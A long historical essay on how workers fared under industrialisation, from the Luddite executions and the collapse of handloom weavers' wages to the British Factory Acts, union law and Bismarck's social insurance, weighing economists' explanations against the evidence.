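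The law covered only the stocking and lace trades, so the best-known executions, those of the Yorkshire Luddites, must have taken place under other laws. A special commission of judges sat at York from 2 to 12 January 1813 to try 64 people, according to the catalogue entry for the official *Report of proceedings under Commissions of Oyer & Terminer and Gaol Delivery* (2007). Luddite Bicentenary's *Baron Thomson passes sentence on the convicted Luddites* (2013) reproduces the judge's closing speech. Thomson condemned five men to death for the attack on Rawfolds mill and ten for robbery or burglary, some of it to get guns. The Crown later spared one of the fifteen and transported him for life. With the three men already hanged for Horsfall's murder, this makes 17 executions, the same total as in the National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. Six more men received seven years' transportation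 for administering secret oaths or helping to do so.

Thomson told the condemned men that machinery did not harm workers, and that "a grosser delusion never could be entertained".

Meanwhile, the framework knitters' committee had pursued a legal remedy, lobbying for more than five months for a bill to regulate the trade. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) describes how the Lords rejected it in a single afternoon in July 1812, after the Earl of Lauderdale objected to any interference in bargains between masters and workmen.

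Binfield lists several reasons why Luddism faded: the troops and spies, lower food prices, some concessions on wages and the use of machines, and the end of the Orders in Council, the trade restrictions that had cut British manufacturers off from foreign markets. Russell thought better living conditions had probably done more than force. The knitters and croppers had no law to hold employers to their concessions.

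### The weavers' boom and collapse

Cotton weavers' earnings had much further to fall. They were close to a building labourer's around 1770 and two or three times as high at their peak, when perhaps one British man in ten was weaving cotton. Acemoglu and Johnson date this "golden age" to 1780–1800. Allen prefers 1793–1814 and checks these dates by estimating weekly earnings. He takes the price of a standard piece of cloth, subtracts the cost of the yarn and the manufacturer's costs, and multiplies the remainder by the number of pieces a good weaver could make in a week. By this method, weavers earned no more than labourers in the late 1780s, and their best years began in the late 1790s.

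Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce the main wage and employment figures, which the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910.

| Year | Power looms | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | Few | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1813 | 2,400 | 212,000 | 107,000 |
| 1820 | 14,150 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1833 | 100,000 | 213,000 | 208,000 |
| 1847 | No figure | 53,000 | 277,000 |

In 1806 a handloom weaver earned about 240 pence a week, twice the 121 pence that the average cotton factory worker earned. By 1820 the weaver earned 99 pence and the factory worker 124, and by 1830 the weaver earned only 75. Allen's figures show that by the middle of the century even a building labourer in Lancashire earned three or four times as much as a hand weaver.

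These are averages, and weavers' pay varied a lot with the cloth and the season. They also don't account for longer hours. Weavers who had once worked perhaps four days a week were working six by the 1830s. Family budgets show a fall in income too. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 25 in 1819 and 12 in 1833. After rent and loom repairs, they had 46s. 9d. left in 1814 and 7s. 9d. in 1833.

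Acemoglu and Johnson treat this as a clear case of automation lowering wages. They are right about the years after 1820, but the earlier fall is harder to explain because so few power looms were running. The best power looms of around 1820 worked about as fast as a good hand weaver, though for longer hours. If each ran for 78 hours a week, against Allen's figure of 47.5 for a hand weaver, all 14,150 of them together did the work of about 23,000 people, or roughly a tenth of the trade. That is enough to push down prices, but it seems unlikely to explain a fall in wages of nearly 60%. The wartime disruption of trade and the 56,000 extra weavers who joined between 1806 and 1820 must have mattered too, so Giddy had been at least partly right about overcrowding.

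### Why so many stayed

Until the 1820s, handloom weavers had few alternatives. Cotton factories added only 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, mostly in spinning, while hand weaving was still growing. Enclosure had made it harder to return to the land. The factories also preferred women and children, who were paid less, so the average factory wage is a poor guide to what a forty-year-old weaver could have earned there.

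Historians have also pointed to the weavers' independence. David Landes wrote that they obstinately refused factory discipline, even for better pay. E. P. Thompson's 1963 history, *The Making of the English Working Class*, was more sympathetic. At home the whole family worked together, talked and sang at the loom, and chose when to eat. People had long associated factories with pauper children, so a man who entered one became a "hand" and lost standing among his neighbours.

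This probably kept some weavers at home, but the timing suggests that jobs mattered more. Factory weaving employed 11,000 people in 1820 and 75,000 in 1833. Once those jobs and others existed, the number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1831 to 135,000 in 1839 and 53,000 in 1847. Old age alone could not have emptied the trade that fast, so many weavers must have left it. Low pay also lasted longer because parishes supplemented it. *The Industrial Revolution* argues that weavers became used to these allowances when Parliament refused to support wages.

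### High wages, the power loom and bargaining power

Allen attributes the power loom to the weavers' prosperity. Their high earnings made saving labour more valuable, so it was profitable to use a loom that was still quite bad.

Cartwright spent about £30,000 on his looms and never made a profit from them. The first commercial success was a loom that William Horrocks of Stockport patented in 1803. It made only 35 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65 after allowing for stoppages. It could compete because it ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and because women tended it for lower pay. Another new machine, which stiffened the yarn with flour paste before weaving, also helped by letting one weaver and an assistant run two looms.

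To test the idea, Allen calculated the return on a mill with 100 looms at the average prices of 1800–1814. The rate of return is the value of *r* that solves

*K* = Σ (*pq* − *c*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*, summed over the years *t* = 1 to 10,

where *K* is the cost of the mill, *p* the price of a piece of cloth, *q* the number of pieces a year and *c* the yearly running costs. Investors expected 10–15%. With the yarn-stiffening machine, a mill reached 15% once its looms ran at 38 picks a minute, close to the actual speed of Horrocks's loom. Allen then supposed that weavers had earned only a labourer's wage. Cloth would have sold for 249 pence a piece instead of 279, and a loom would have needed about 64 picks a minute to pay. Power looms reached that speed only around 1820, after two decades of improvement in mills that were already using them. Without the golden age, he concludes, the power loom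 might never have been invented.

The last step is speculative, because someone might have financed the extra development anyway. Allen's best supporting evidence comes from Ulster's linen industry. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen. By the 1840s they had nearly replaced hand weaving of cotton in Britain, but Irish weavers still made linen by hand for about a shilling a day. After the Famine reduced the labour supply and wages rose, manufacturers began to install power looms. The Famine changed much else in Ireland, but the order of events is what Allen's theory predicts.

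After 1820 power looms quickly became faster, reaching 76 picks a minute in 1822, about 100 in 1836 and 130 in 1842. Every gain lowered the price of cloth, and hand weavers had to accept the lower price.

Allen's theory explains why the machine arrived when it did. Acemoglu and Johnson focus more on why workers got so little of the gain, and they think technology is only part of the reason. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and the law banned unions until 1824. Yet nobody prosecuted employers for agreeing not to hire workers who had left another local mill.

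This argument is most convincing for factory workers, whose real wages hardly rose between about 1820 and 1850 although the mills needed them. Handloom weavers were in a weaker position, because a strike by people whom the employer is trying to replace may only speed up the replacement. Votes might have helped them more than a union, since they mainly wanted a law. Even so, by the 1830s a minimum price for hand-woven cloth would have done little for them unless it also applied to power-loom cloth.

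### Ricardo's chapter on machinery

In 1817 the economist John Barton wrote to Ricardo that machinery could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo rejected the idea at first but accepted it in his 1821 chapter "On Machinery", using a simple numerical example.

A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and equipment and £13,000 is for wages. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000. He keeps £2,000 as profit and uses the rest to pay wages the next year. One year he has half of the workers build a machine instead. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 but only £7,500 of goods. He takes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for wages instead of £13,000. His capital is still worth £20,000 and his profit is unchanged, but he can pay fewer than half of his former workers.

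While sentencing men to death, a judge called the workers' belief that machines often hurt them a delusion. Eight years later, Ricardo concluded that this belief "is not founded on prejudice and error".

Scholars disagree about how far Ricardo had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson see a major reversal, and they quote a letter of June 1821 in which he accepted that if machines could do all the work, nobody would need labour. Joel Mokyr and colleagues read the chapter as a claim about the short run, and think Ricardo still expected higher productivity to lead to more saving and eventually to more demand for workers. The chapter partly supports both readings. Ricardo thought that cheaper goods might allow the owner to save more and hire again, and he warned that discouraging machinery would send capital abroad. But he did not say when the dismissed workers would be back at work, and nothing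 in his example guarantees that they would be.

What persuaded Ricardo is also uncertain. Acemoglu and Johnson think events changed his mind, since he had already heard Barton's argument and dismissed it. But several historians of economics have noted that the chapter closely resembles Barton's reasoning. Ricardo's example does not include weavers, so it cannot settle the question.

### The inquiries of 1834–1841

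In 1834, weavers' petitions led the Commons to appoint a committee, which took evidence into 1835. Witnesses reported that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of provisions in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825. The weavers had a reason to exaggerate, but Acemoglu and Johnson note that people with no sympathy for them gave similar accounts.

A minimum wage was again under discussion, and John Fielden, a cotton manufacturer and member of Parliament, recommended it to the committee. Hansard records that on 28 July 1835 John Maxwell presented a petition from the weavers of Kirkintilloch in Scotland for relief and a "board of trade", a local body that would set rates of pay. The Commons rejected the bill to create such boards, and later attempts also failed. Members had long treated the question as closed. In a debate on another petition, according to Hansard, the minister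 Charles Grant cited earlier committees that had found a legal minimum wage "inadmissible in principle, impracticable in point of fact".

A royal commission followed in 1837. Its leading member was Nassau Senior, co-author of the Poor Law report. The final report of 1841 blamed an excess of weavers and rejected legal control of wages. It recommended cheaper food and better schooling but offered the weavers no compensation.

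Compensation would have been expensive but possible. In 1830, raising 240,000 weavers from 75 pence a week to the old factory average of about 120 would have cost some £2.3 million a year, around a third of what England and Wales then spent on poor relief. Giddy objected that such help would attract more people into a dying trade. Limiting payments to weavers already in the trade would have avoided this problem, but neither the 1808 debate nor the 1811 committee report distinguished them from newcomers.

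## Factory Acts and legal trade unions in Britain, 1833–1875

Parliament began to regulate textile mills in the same years that it refused a minimum wage to the handloom weavers those mills were replacing. Between 1833 and 1853 it limited the working hours of children and women in textile factories, and in practice those of most men too. Trade unions, however, had no secure legal right to their own funds until 1871, and strikers could face conspiracy charges until 1875.

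### What the Acts required

Parliament had limited the hours of some factory children since 1802, with little effect. In the text of the *Factories Act 1833* it conceded that mill owners had evaded the earlier laws, partly because no proper officers had the job of enforcing them. The main Acts that followed set these limits:

| Act | Children under 13 | Ages 13 to 17 | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1833 | None under 9; up to 9 hours a day and 48 a week, with 2 hours of school a day | 12 hours a day, 69 a week, no night work | No limit |
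| 1844 | None under 8; usually 6½ hours a day, with 3 hours of school | As before | Same as ages 13 to 17 |
| 1847 | As in 1844 | 10 hours a day, 58 a week | Same |
| 1850 | As in 1844 | 10½ hours on weekdays, 60 a week, within fixed times | Same |

The 1833 Act covered powered mills that worked cotton, wool, flax or silk, though silk mills could hire children under nine. Every Monday a child had to bring the employer a schoolmaster's ticket showing attendance for the previous week. Parliament provided no money for the schools, but an inspector could order the employer to deduct up to a penny from each shilling of the child's wages to pay for lessons. An employer who broke the law faced a fine of £1 to £20, and a parent who knowingly allowed it could be fined 20 shillings.

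According to UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation*, the 1844 Act also required employers to fence off dangerous machinery and banned them from having children or young people clean it while it was moving. In return for accepting shorter hours, mill owners could employ children from the age of eight, a year younger than before.

### Inspectors, magistrates and relays

Parliament's main innovation in 1833 was to appoint four paid inspectors. They could enter a mill whenever it was running, question people under oath, make binding rules and impose fines themselves. Even with eight sub-inspectors, they were very few for all the textile mills in the United Kingdom. The best known was Leonard Horner, a former linen merchant who supervised Lancashire from 1836 to 1859. According to Martin's *Leonard Horner*, he settled most paperwork offences by persuasion and went to court mainly over working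 hours, when persuasion had failed.

Horner had good reason to avoid the courts. Many magistrates were manufacturers, and they could acquit on a technicality, set a trivial fine or ignore the intimidation of witnesses who worked for the accused. In 1844 Parliament removed the inspectors' power to act as magistrates, which made them depend even more on these courts. Fines were often small. In a list of prosecutions that the National Archives reproduces, William Kirk of Burnley paid £3 plus £1 in costs for employing two young people without age certificates, and the prosecution dropped another summons because trade was bad.

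Ages were hard to check because England had no civil registration of births until 1837. A surgeon had only to certify that a child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old. In a report reproduced by The Peel Web, one inspector complained of parents who forged baptism certificates so their children could earn a full twelve hours' wages. Horner tried using height and teeth as evidence of age.

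The longest dispute was about relays. The 1844 Act allowed work at any time in the fifteen hours between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night. After Parliament cut the daily limit to ten hours, some owners used relays to keep their machines running longer, sending workers out for odd hours during the day and calling them back. An inspector who found a girl of fourteen at her machine at seven in the evening could not tell whether she had worked nine hours or thirteen. A mill owner with over a thousand workers told Horner that relays would let him cheat any inspector, even one who lived in the mill.

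In March 1850 Lord Ashley, the Acts' main champion in the Commons, read out a letter about a factory in Stalybridge where 335 women and young people worked this way. According to Hansard, some lived two miles away, so an hour off was useless to them. John Bright, a mill owner and MP for Manchester, called for the writer's name, but Ashley refused to give it.

Magistrates in different towns disagreed about whether relays were legal. Karl Marx gives an extreme example in *Capital* (text reproduced by Bibliomania). A cotton spinner named Eskrigge proposed a relay scheme to his inspector, who rejected it. When another spinner was tried in Stockport for using the same scheme, Eskrigge was one of the magistrates who acquitted him. Eskrigge then adopted the scheme in his own mill. In 1850 the Court of Exchequer ruled for the owners. Baron Parke thought Parliament had probably meant to ban relays,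 but that the Act's wording was too unclear to punish anyone.

Ashley asked Parliament to state the ban explicitly. The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, offered a compromise, described by a later factory inspector quoted in Spartacus Educational's *1850 Factory Act*. Women and young people would work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., or 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. in winter, with an hour and a half for meals. This made relays pointless but added two hours to the legal week. Ashley accepted, and many workers who had campaigned with him felt betrayed. The new rule did not cover children, so owners could use them in relays to help the men after the women had gone home, until Parliament stopped this in 1853.

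### Who supported the Acts

The campaign began with short-time committees of factory workers in Lancashire and Yorkshire, who wanted a ten-hour day for everyone, including men. Parliament would not limit men's hours because it regarded men as free to make their own bargains. But a spinner could not work without the children who pieced together his broken threads, so a limit on their day would also limit his. The 1833 Act disappointed the committees because, by restricting young children to nine hours a day, it encouraged owners to use two sets of children and keep the men working for twelve hours or more.

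The operatives had no vote, so they needed allies. Several of these allies were Tories and evangelical Christians who saw the mills as a moral evil. Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire land steward, publicised the treatment of factory children in 1830. Michael Sadler then chaired a Commons committee that collected shocking testimony from mill workers. The campaign had selected and coached the witnesses, and even Friedrich Engels considered Sadler's report too biased. Ashley took over in Parliament after Sadler lost his seat in 1832. He failed to get a ten-hour limit into bills in 1838, 1839 and 1841 (richardjohnbr, 2011, *factory reform in 1840s revised version*). By 1840, though, the inspectors also wanted further reform.

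Many landowners also supported factory reform because manufacturers were campaigning against the Corn Laws, the duties on imported grain that kept up farm prices and rents. Parliament repealed these duties in 1846 and passed the Ten Hours Act the next year, with the votes of many Tories who resented the manufacturers' victory. Revenge can't be the whole explanation, since Oastler and Sadler had begun campaigning for shorter hours long before the repeal. The slump of 1847 also helped the Act pass. With many mills already on short time, it was harder to argue that a ten-hour day would ruin them.

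Some manufacturers supported regulation. John Fielden, who owned one of the largest cotton firms in the country, took charge of the Ten Hours Bill when Ashley was out of Parliament. The bill failed by only ten votes in 1846 and passed easily in 1847, according to an account quoted in Spartacus Educational's *1847 Factory Act*. In *Factory Regulation*, the economist Howard Marvel (1977) suggested that large owners might have wanted the 1833 Act because it would raise their competitors' costs more than their own. Small, rural water-powered mills employed relatively more children than big steam-powered mills in towns. They also worked long days to make up time lost to droughts and floods, while the steam-powered mills ran regularly.

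Marvel's theory fits the structure of the industry, but some facts count against it. The 1833 Act gave water mills special permission to make up lost time, though only three hours a week. Some of the largest firms also used water power, including Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire, whose owner Robert Hyde Greg published a pamphlet against the ten-hour day. Martin thinks most textile manufacturers in 1833 were hostile to the Act or ambivalent about it.

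None of these groups proposed to help people whom the factories had put out of work. The Acts applied only inside the mills, so handloom weavers gained at most a little, if regulation made factory cloth more expensive. Fielden had supported a minimum wage for the weavers in the 1830s without success, but his bill to limit factory hours passed in 1847.

### Whether the Acts reduced child labour

Early historians credited the Acts with driving children out of the mills. Nardinelli's *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) argued that the decline in child employment began before any effective law, and that new machinery and rising family incomes caused most of it. In a 1788 survey of 143 water mills, two-thirds of the workers on powered machinery were children. In 1835, before inspectors began to enforce the new Act, only 43% of workers in a survey of 982 mills were under eighteen. This comparison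 exaggerates the decline because the earlier survey left out steam mills, where children were always less common, but that omission probably does not account for all of it.

Nardinelli's main evidence comes from the factory inspectors' returns. The number of textile workers under thirteen fell from 56,000 (15.9% of the workforce) in 1835 to 33,000 (7.9%) in 1838. By 1850 the share was 6.8%. He treats the Act as a tax on child labour, because employers had to arrange shifts and schooling for any child they hired.

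The sudden drop after 1835 seems to be the best evidence that the law had some effect, because machinery does not normally change an industry that quickly. Nardinelli estimates that children made up about 14% of workers in steam mills and 21% in water mills in 1835. Even if steam mills had replaced every water mill, the overall share would have fallen only to about 14%. In Manchester, where steam was dominant, children's share was 11%, still well above the 1838 figure. However, the returns record the ages that parents and surgeons gave. An eleven-year-old who passed as thirteen would no longer be counted as a child and would go on working twelve hours a day.

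*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) uses mill records to check how many working children the 1851 census missed. Since 1844 the law had required factories to keep school registers and age certificates for part-time child workers. You and Tertzakian searched the census for the 208 children in the registers for Quarry Bank and for the Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire, and traced 184. The census gave a cotton job for 116 of these and listed nearly all the others only as scholars, so it missed about a third of child workers in these mills.

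If the census missed the same proportion elsewhere, the textile industry employed between 58,000 (correcting only the cotton figures) and 72,000 (correcting those for the whole industry) children aged eight to twelve in 1851. The steep decline after 1833 did not happen, according to You and Tertzakian. They also note that the share of children at the Strutt mills rose from 17.9% in 1838 to 22.0% in 1841, before falling to 11.5% in 1844.

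Their evidence shows that large, modern mills went on using children. Quarry Bank installed power looms in 1836 and self-acting mules, which needed less skill to operate, in 1838, but still had 36 part-time children among its 406 workers in 1851. The evidence is weaker for 1835 to 1838, because the Strutt figures start in 1838, after the drop in the inspectors' returns. The national totals also cover different groups. The census recorded children by trade, including those who worked at home, while the inspectors counted only factory workers. Even uncorrected, the census gives about 48,000 children in textiles, so much of the gap is not due to missed factory children.

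In Nardinelli's figures, the number of child workers fell, then rose again from about 1860 until compulsory schooling reduced it in the 1880s. An Act of 1874 caused a temporary jump. It raised the minimum working age from eight to ten but exempted children who had already started, so many families sent theirs to work early.

The Acts' clearest effect was probably on hours, which these counts don't measure. After 1844 an eight-year-old in a mill that followed the law worked about half a day and went to school for three hours. Families bore part of the cost. Quarry Bank paid its part-time children 1s. 3d. a week, half the lowest full-time wage.

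Outside textiles, most children had no such protection until the 1860s. You and Tertzakian estimate that cotton employed only about a tenth of all working children aged eight to twelve in 1851. The Act of 1867 extended the rules to other factories with fifty or more workers, and to workplaces of any size in some industries, such as iron and printing.

### How unions became legal

The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to agree to seek higher wages or shorter hours. Magistrates could jail them for up to three months without a jury. In 1824 the radical politician Joseph Hume got the Acts repealed with the help of Francis Place, a London tailor who expected unions to fade away once the laws that provoked them were gone. A wave of strikes followed. In 1825 Parliament passed a stricter law that still let workers bargain together over wages and hours but made it a crime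 to "molest" or "obstruct" anyone. Judges could apply those words to much ordinary picketing.

Prosecutors could still use other laws against trade unionists. In 1834 a court sentenced six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to seven years' transportation for administering secret oaths in their union. The charge was based on a law passed after the naval mutinies of 1797.

Unions of skilled workers grew anyway, especially after 1850, and collected large funds for strikes, sickness and unemployment. In 1867 the boilermakers' union tried to recover money that a local official had kept. The judges ruled in *Hornby v Close* that the union could not use a law protecting friendly societies, because some of its aims were in restraint of trade. This left unions with little legal protection against officials who stole their funds.

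In 1867, the Second Reform Act gave the vote to many male workers in the towns and roughly doubled the electorate. Both parties now had reason to care about union members' opinions. William Gladstone's Liberal government passed the Trade Union Act of 1871, which protected union funds and ended the rule that a union was unlawful merely because it restrained trade. But a second Act passed at the same time kept harsh penalties for picketing, and in 1872 a judge sent striking London gas workers to prison for conspiracy.

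Union members campaigned against the picketing law at the 1874 election, which the Conservatives won. In 1875 Benjamin Disraeli's government legalised peaceful picketing. Strikers could no longer be charged with conspiracy unless their actions would have been a crime if done by one person. The government also made breach of an employment contract a civil matter, so workers no longer risked prison for walking out. Most farm labourers and many miners did not get the vote until 1884.

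By 1875, a union could build up a strike fund, sue anyone who stole it, call a strike and post pickets at the gate. The handloom weavers had not been able to do any of this safely, and they had asked Parliament for a list of prices because they could not get employers to keep to one. Cotton spinners used their position to bargain over the machines. Under the Oldham wage list of the mid-1870s, employers and spinners shared the gain when spinning mules ran faster.

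Even so, legal rights alone would probably not have saved the weavers, who, unlike the spinners, could not stop a mill.

### Why wages rose after 1850

British workers' real wages rose strongly in the second half of the nineteenth century, after the long lag known as Engels' pause. There are at least four explanations. In Allen's model, profits paid for so much new capital that labour became relatively scarce. Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise new tasks in railways and heavy industry, and in the repair, design and clerical work that modern factories needed. They also think votes and unions helped workers claim a share of the gains. A fourth explanation is cheaper food after the repeal of the Corn Laws.

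The timing suggests that votes and unions did not start the rise in real wages. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves report wide agreement that average real wages were growing steadily from the mid or late 1830s, thirty years before most urban workers could vote. For cotton factory workers, steady growth began only about 1850, still well before the union laws of the 1870s. Unions were also small, with only about one worker in ten belonging to one as late as 1892. They could have raised pay for some non-members, since a wage list often covered a whole district, but they are unlikely to have raised the national average by much before 1875.

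Cheaper food does not explain the improvement between 1850 and the mid-1870s. In an index by George Wood, who also compiled the weavers' wages, average money wages rose by about half over that period, while retail prices also rose somewhat. Cheap food became important later, when American grain arrived in large quantities and wheat prices fell steeply. Repeal may still have helped earlier by stopping food from getting more expensive as the population grew.

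Capital accumulation is much harder to separate from new tasks, because railways involved both. They absorbed a large part of British investment in the 1840s, and their workforce grew from some 60,000 in 1850 to about 275,000 by 1873. That was still only about 2% of the British workforce, so if new tasks explain the rise in wages, most of them must have been elsewhere, in industries such as engineering that supplied the railways or in trades that used them. Pay also rose in cotton mills, where the work changed less. Mills may have had to compete with better jobs elsewhere, as the new-task explanation implies, or capital may have made labour scarce everywhere. The spinners' unions may also have contributed.

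The case for law and bargaining is stronger on hours than on weekly pay. A woman in a textile mill could legally work up to 69 hours a week after 1844 and up to 60 after 1850. If she worked the maximum and her weekly pay stayed the same, she earned 15% more per hour, which a series of weekly wages would not show. Ashley told the Commons in 1850 that pay had fallen slightly in some mills and risen in others, and that cotton cloth exports were about 12% higher in 1848–49 than in 1845–46. He had selected the mills, and the export figures are a poor test of the ten-hour day because relays of workers had kept many machines running longer. But the collapse manufacturers had predicted did not occur.

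The gains came too late for many workers who had lost their trade, since a handloom weaver who was thirty in 1820 was sixty by 1850.

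## Compulsory social insurance in Germany and Britain, 1883–1911

In 1878, three years after Britain legalised peaceful picketing, Germany banned most of its trade unions along with its socialist party. In the 1880s the same government created the first national system of compulsory insurance for workers. A sick factory worker could now claim money as a right and keep his vote, which he would have lost on poor relief.

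### The socialist vote and the ban of 1878

Germany became a single state in 1871 and industrialised quickly. From 1882 to 1895, employment grew by 57% in metals and machinery and by 81% in chemicals. Most men over 25 could vote for the national parliament, the Reichstag, and a growing number of workers voted socialist. The socialists' share of the vote rose from 3.2% in 1871 to 9.1% in 1877 (Kersting, *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, 2025). Their programme combined practical reforms, such as a ten-hour working day and more rights for unions, with the abolition of private property.

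In 1878 two men separately tried to kill the emperor. The government blamed the socialists without clear evidence, and the Reichstag passed a law against them. Within a year officials had banned over 200 associations, including singing clubs, and 400 publications. But socialists could still stand for the Reichstag as individuals. Kersting finds no sign that banning local organisations reduced the socialist vote, although he cites another study that found expelling the party's leaders from cities did.

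The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, then began to offer workers concessions alongside the repression. When the Reichstag opened in November 1881, he read out the emperor's message announcing the social insurance programme (German History in Documents and Images, *Kaiser Wilhelm I's Royal Proclamation on Social Policy*). Bismarck wrote that year that he wanted to "create a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed". In 1884 he told the Reichstag that if workers had a right to work while they were healthy, and care when they were sick or old, the socialists would fail to win them over.

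Bismarck had other reasons for the reform too. *Bismarck's Health Insurance and the Mortality Decline* (Bauernschuster, Driva and Hornung, 2019) points out that it moved part of the cost of poor relief from public funds to workers and employers. It also let him help workers without regulating factories, which he thought would harm the economy. He replied "Where is danger ever completely ruled out?" when an inspector warned him of the risk of an explosion at his own paper factory.

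### What the three laws provided

| | Sickness (1883) | Accidents (1884) | Disability and old age (1889) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had cover | Manual workers in factories, mines, shipyards and similar workplaces | At first, workers in dangerous industries | Most wage earners, including farm workers and servants |
| Who paid | Workers two-thirds, employers one-third | Employers | Workers and employers equally, with a state subsidy for each pension |
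| Main benefit | At least half the average local wage, and medical care | Up to two-thirds of earnings | A pension averaging 18% of wages |
| How long it lasted | 13 weeks | From the 14th week until recovery | From age 70, or during disability |

The sickness law took effect in December 1884. Its benefits included free medicine, up to 26 weeks in hospital, three weeks of maternity pay and a grant to the family if the worker died. Workers and employers elected the boards of the local funds that ran the scheme. Many of the poorest people, including servants and day labourers, had no cover. Farm workers were not covered until 1911, according to *Gesetz über die Krankenversicherung vom 22. Mai 1883*, a summary on a German trade union history site.

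Accident insurance replaced each employer's individual liability for injuries with a collective fund. A companion summary, *Unfallversicherungsgesetz vom 6. Juli 1884*, explains that an employer's contribution depended on the size of the firm and the danger of the work. Workers paid nothing into the accident fund, but the sickness funds covered the first 13 weeks of an injury, so workers still paid most of the cost of minor accidents through their sickness contributions.

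The pension scheme started in 1891. Deutschlandmuseum's *The origin of statutory retirement insurance* puts contributions at 1.7% of wages and the qualifying period at 30 years of work. Old-age pensions were rare. Only 1.1–1.6% of insured people reached 70 between 1891 and 1904, and by 1900 there were twice as many disability claims as old-age claims. The museum says few people lived to collect a pension because average life expectancy was only about 40, but that average is misleading because so many Germans died as infants.

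In the 1880s, social insurance was mostly health insurance, which made up 89% of the system's spending before 1890. It is also the part whose effects researchers have measured best.

### Whether health insurance saved lives

Death rates in Prussia, which contained about two-thirds of Germany's population, began a long decline in the mid-1880s. This could have had many causes, including better food and cleaner water. To isolate the effect of insurance, Bauernschuster and colleagues used the fact that manual workers had to join the scheme while public servants did not. Both groups lived mainly in towns, so general improvements in urban life should have helped both. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's change from the other's:

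effect = (change in workers' death rate) − (change in public servants' death rate).

Researchers calculated death rates for 13 manual occupations and for public servants in all 36 Prussian districts, for every year from 1877 to 1900. Before the reform, the two groups' death rates moved roughly in parallel, apart from an unexplained deviation in 1883. Afterwards, workers' death rates rose slightly for two years and then fell faster than those of public servants.

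By the end of the century, the insurance had reduced workers' annual death rate by 1.2 to 2.1 per 1,000, or 6.2–11.4% of its 1884 level. The rate fell by 4.8 per 1,000 in total over that period, so most of the decline would have happened without the insurance.

Miners are a useful comparison because they had had compulsory health insurance since 1854, so the reform changed little for them. Their death rate showed no substantial fall after 1884. In many other industries, the decline began at about the same time, and it was no larger where wages rose fastest. This is evidence against safer workplaces or higher wages as the explanation, since their effects should have varied with conditions in each industry.

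The denominators of the death rates are weaker, because the government counted people by occupation only in 1882, 1895 and 1907. The rates for other years rely on estimates of how many people did each job. Healthy young people moving into factory work could also have lowered workers' death rate, even without insurance.

A second comparison avoids this problem by looking at everyone in a county. Overall death rates fell more in counties that had more manual workers before the reform, an effect equal to 0.83 fewer deaths per 1,000 people in an average county. About 15% of the population was eligible for insurance, and another 25% were relatives who might have benefited. If the whole reduction was among these two groups, their death rate fell by about 2 per 1,000, close to the top of the first estimate's range.

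Insurance had a surprisingly large effect, given that doctors in the 1880s could cure few infections. Most of the fall in deaths came from infectious diseases, especially tuberculosis, and deaths fell more where funds spent more on doctors and treatment. Spending on sick pay made no measurable difference. Bauernschuster and colleagues think doctors mainly spread new knowledge about hygiene to families who could not otherwise have afforded to see one. Without insurance, a consultation could cost 60–70% of a worker's weekly wage. Funds also sent inspectors to patients' homes, at first to catch people pretending to be ill. The Leipzig fund's inspectors made about 229,000 visits in 1896.

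This explanation is plausible, though the death records cannot show what doctors told their patients. Sick pay may also have helped in ways that did not affect death rates, such as keeping families out of debt.

### Why the socialists gained votes

The socialists won more votes than any other party in 1890, the year Bismarck lost office and the Reichstag let the anti-socialist law lapse. If Bismarck's aim was to weaken them, the reform failed, though they might have done even better without it. Kersting therefore asks whether their vote grew more in places where the reform changed more.

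This is possible because about 35% of manual workers already had health insurance. The figure was 100% in mining and about 60% in textiles, but only 18% in building and timber. For each of Prussia's 229 constituencies, Kersting calculated

newly insured share = (manual workers − workers already insured) / population.

He then compared the results of seven elections from 1874 to 1890, allowing for each constituency's share of manual workers, who tended to vote socialist. Until 1881, constituencies with many uninsured workers showed no unusual trend. In 1884, each extra percentage point of newly insured people was associated with a gain of about 0.75 percentage points in the socialist vote.

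Suppose manual workers make up 8% of the population in two constituencies. The reform newly insures 3.2% of the population in a textile town where 60% of these workers already have insurance, and 6.6% in a building district where 18% do. Kersting's estimate implies that the socialist vote would rise by about 2.5 percentage points more in the building district.

The Berlin School of Economics' *How Bismarck's Welfare Reform Boosted Support for the Socialist Movement* says the effect is large enough to explain most of the socialists' gain between 1881 and 1884. The average gain was 2.05 points, and a constituency with a newly insured share one standard deviation higher gained 1.6 points more, or about 80% of that average. But the method only compares constituencies with each other, so it can't show how much of the overall gain the reform caused. As Kersting acknowledges, it would not detect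 an effect that raised or lowered the socialist vote equally everywhere.

His explanation is based on what political scientists call issue ownership, meaning that voters see one party as the most credible on a subject. A government that adopts a rival's policy may take over the issue, since it can pass laws and the rival can't. But voters may conclude that the government acted only because it feared the rival, and that more votes for the rival will bring more reform.

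Bismarck helped the socialists claim credit for social reform. In March 1884 he insisted that his government deserved the credit, as German History in Documents and Images notes in its introduction to the speech. But in November he admitted to the Reichstag that even this modest progress would not have happened without the socialists and the fear of them. Socialists quoted the admission in their campaigns. In 1886 Berlin's police chief reported that the party was gaining influence partly because it could credibly claim to have achieved social reform.

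The socialists had already gained votes by the 1884 election, but the insurance did not start until that December, so nobody had yet received benefits. Kersting takes this as evidence that economic benefits did not produce the votes. But newly insured workers also knew that their employers would soon deduct contributions from their wages. Many workers were unenthusiastic at first, and the socialists had voted against the scheme because they wanted something more comprehensive. Some of the 1884 vote may have been a protest, although this would not easily explain why the gains lasted once workers were receiving benefits.

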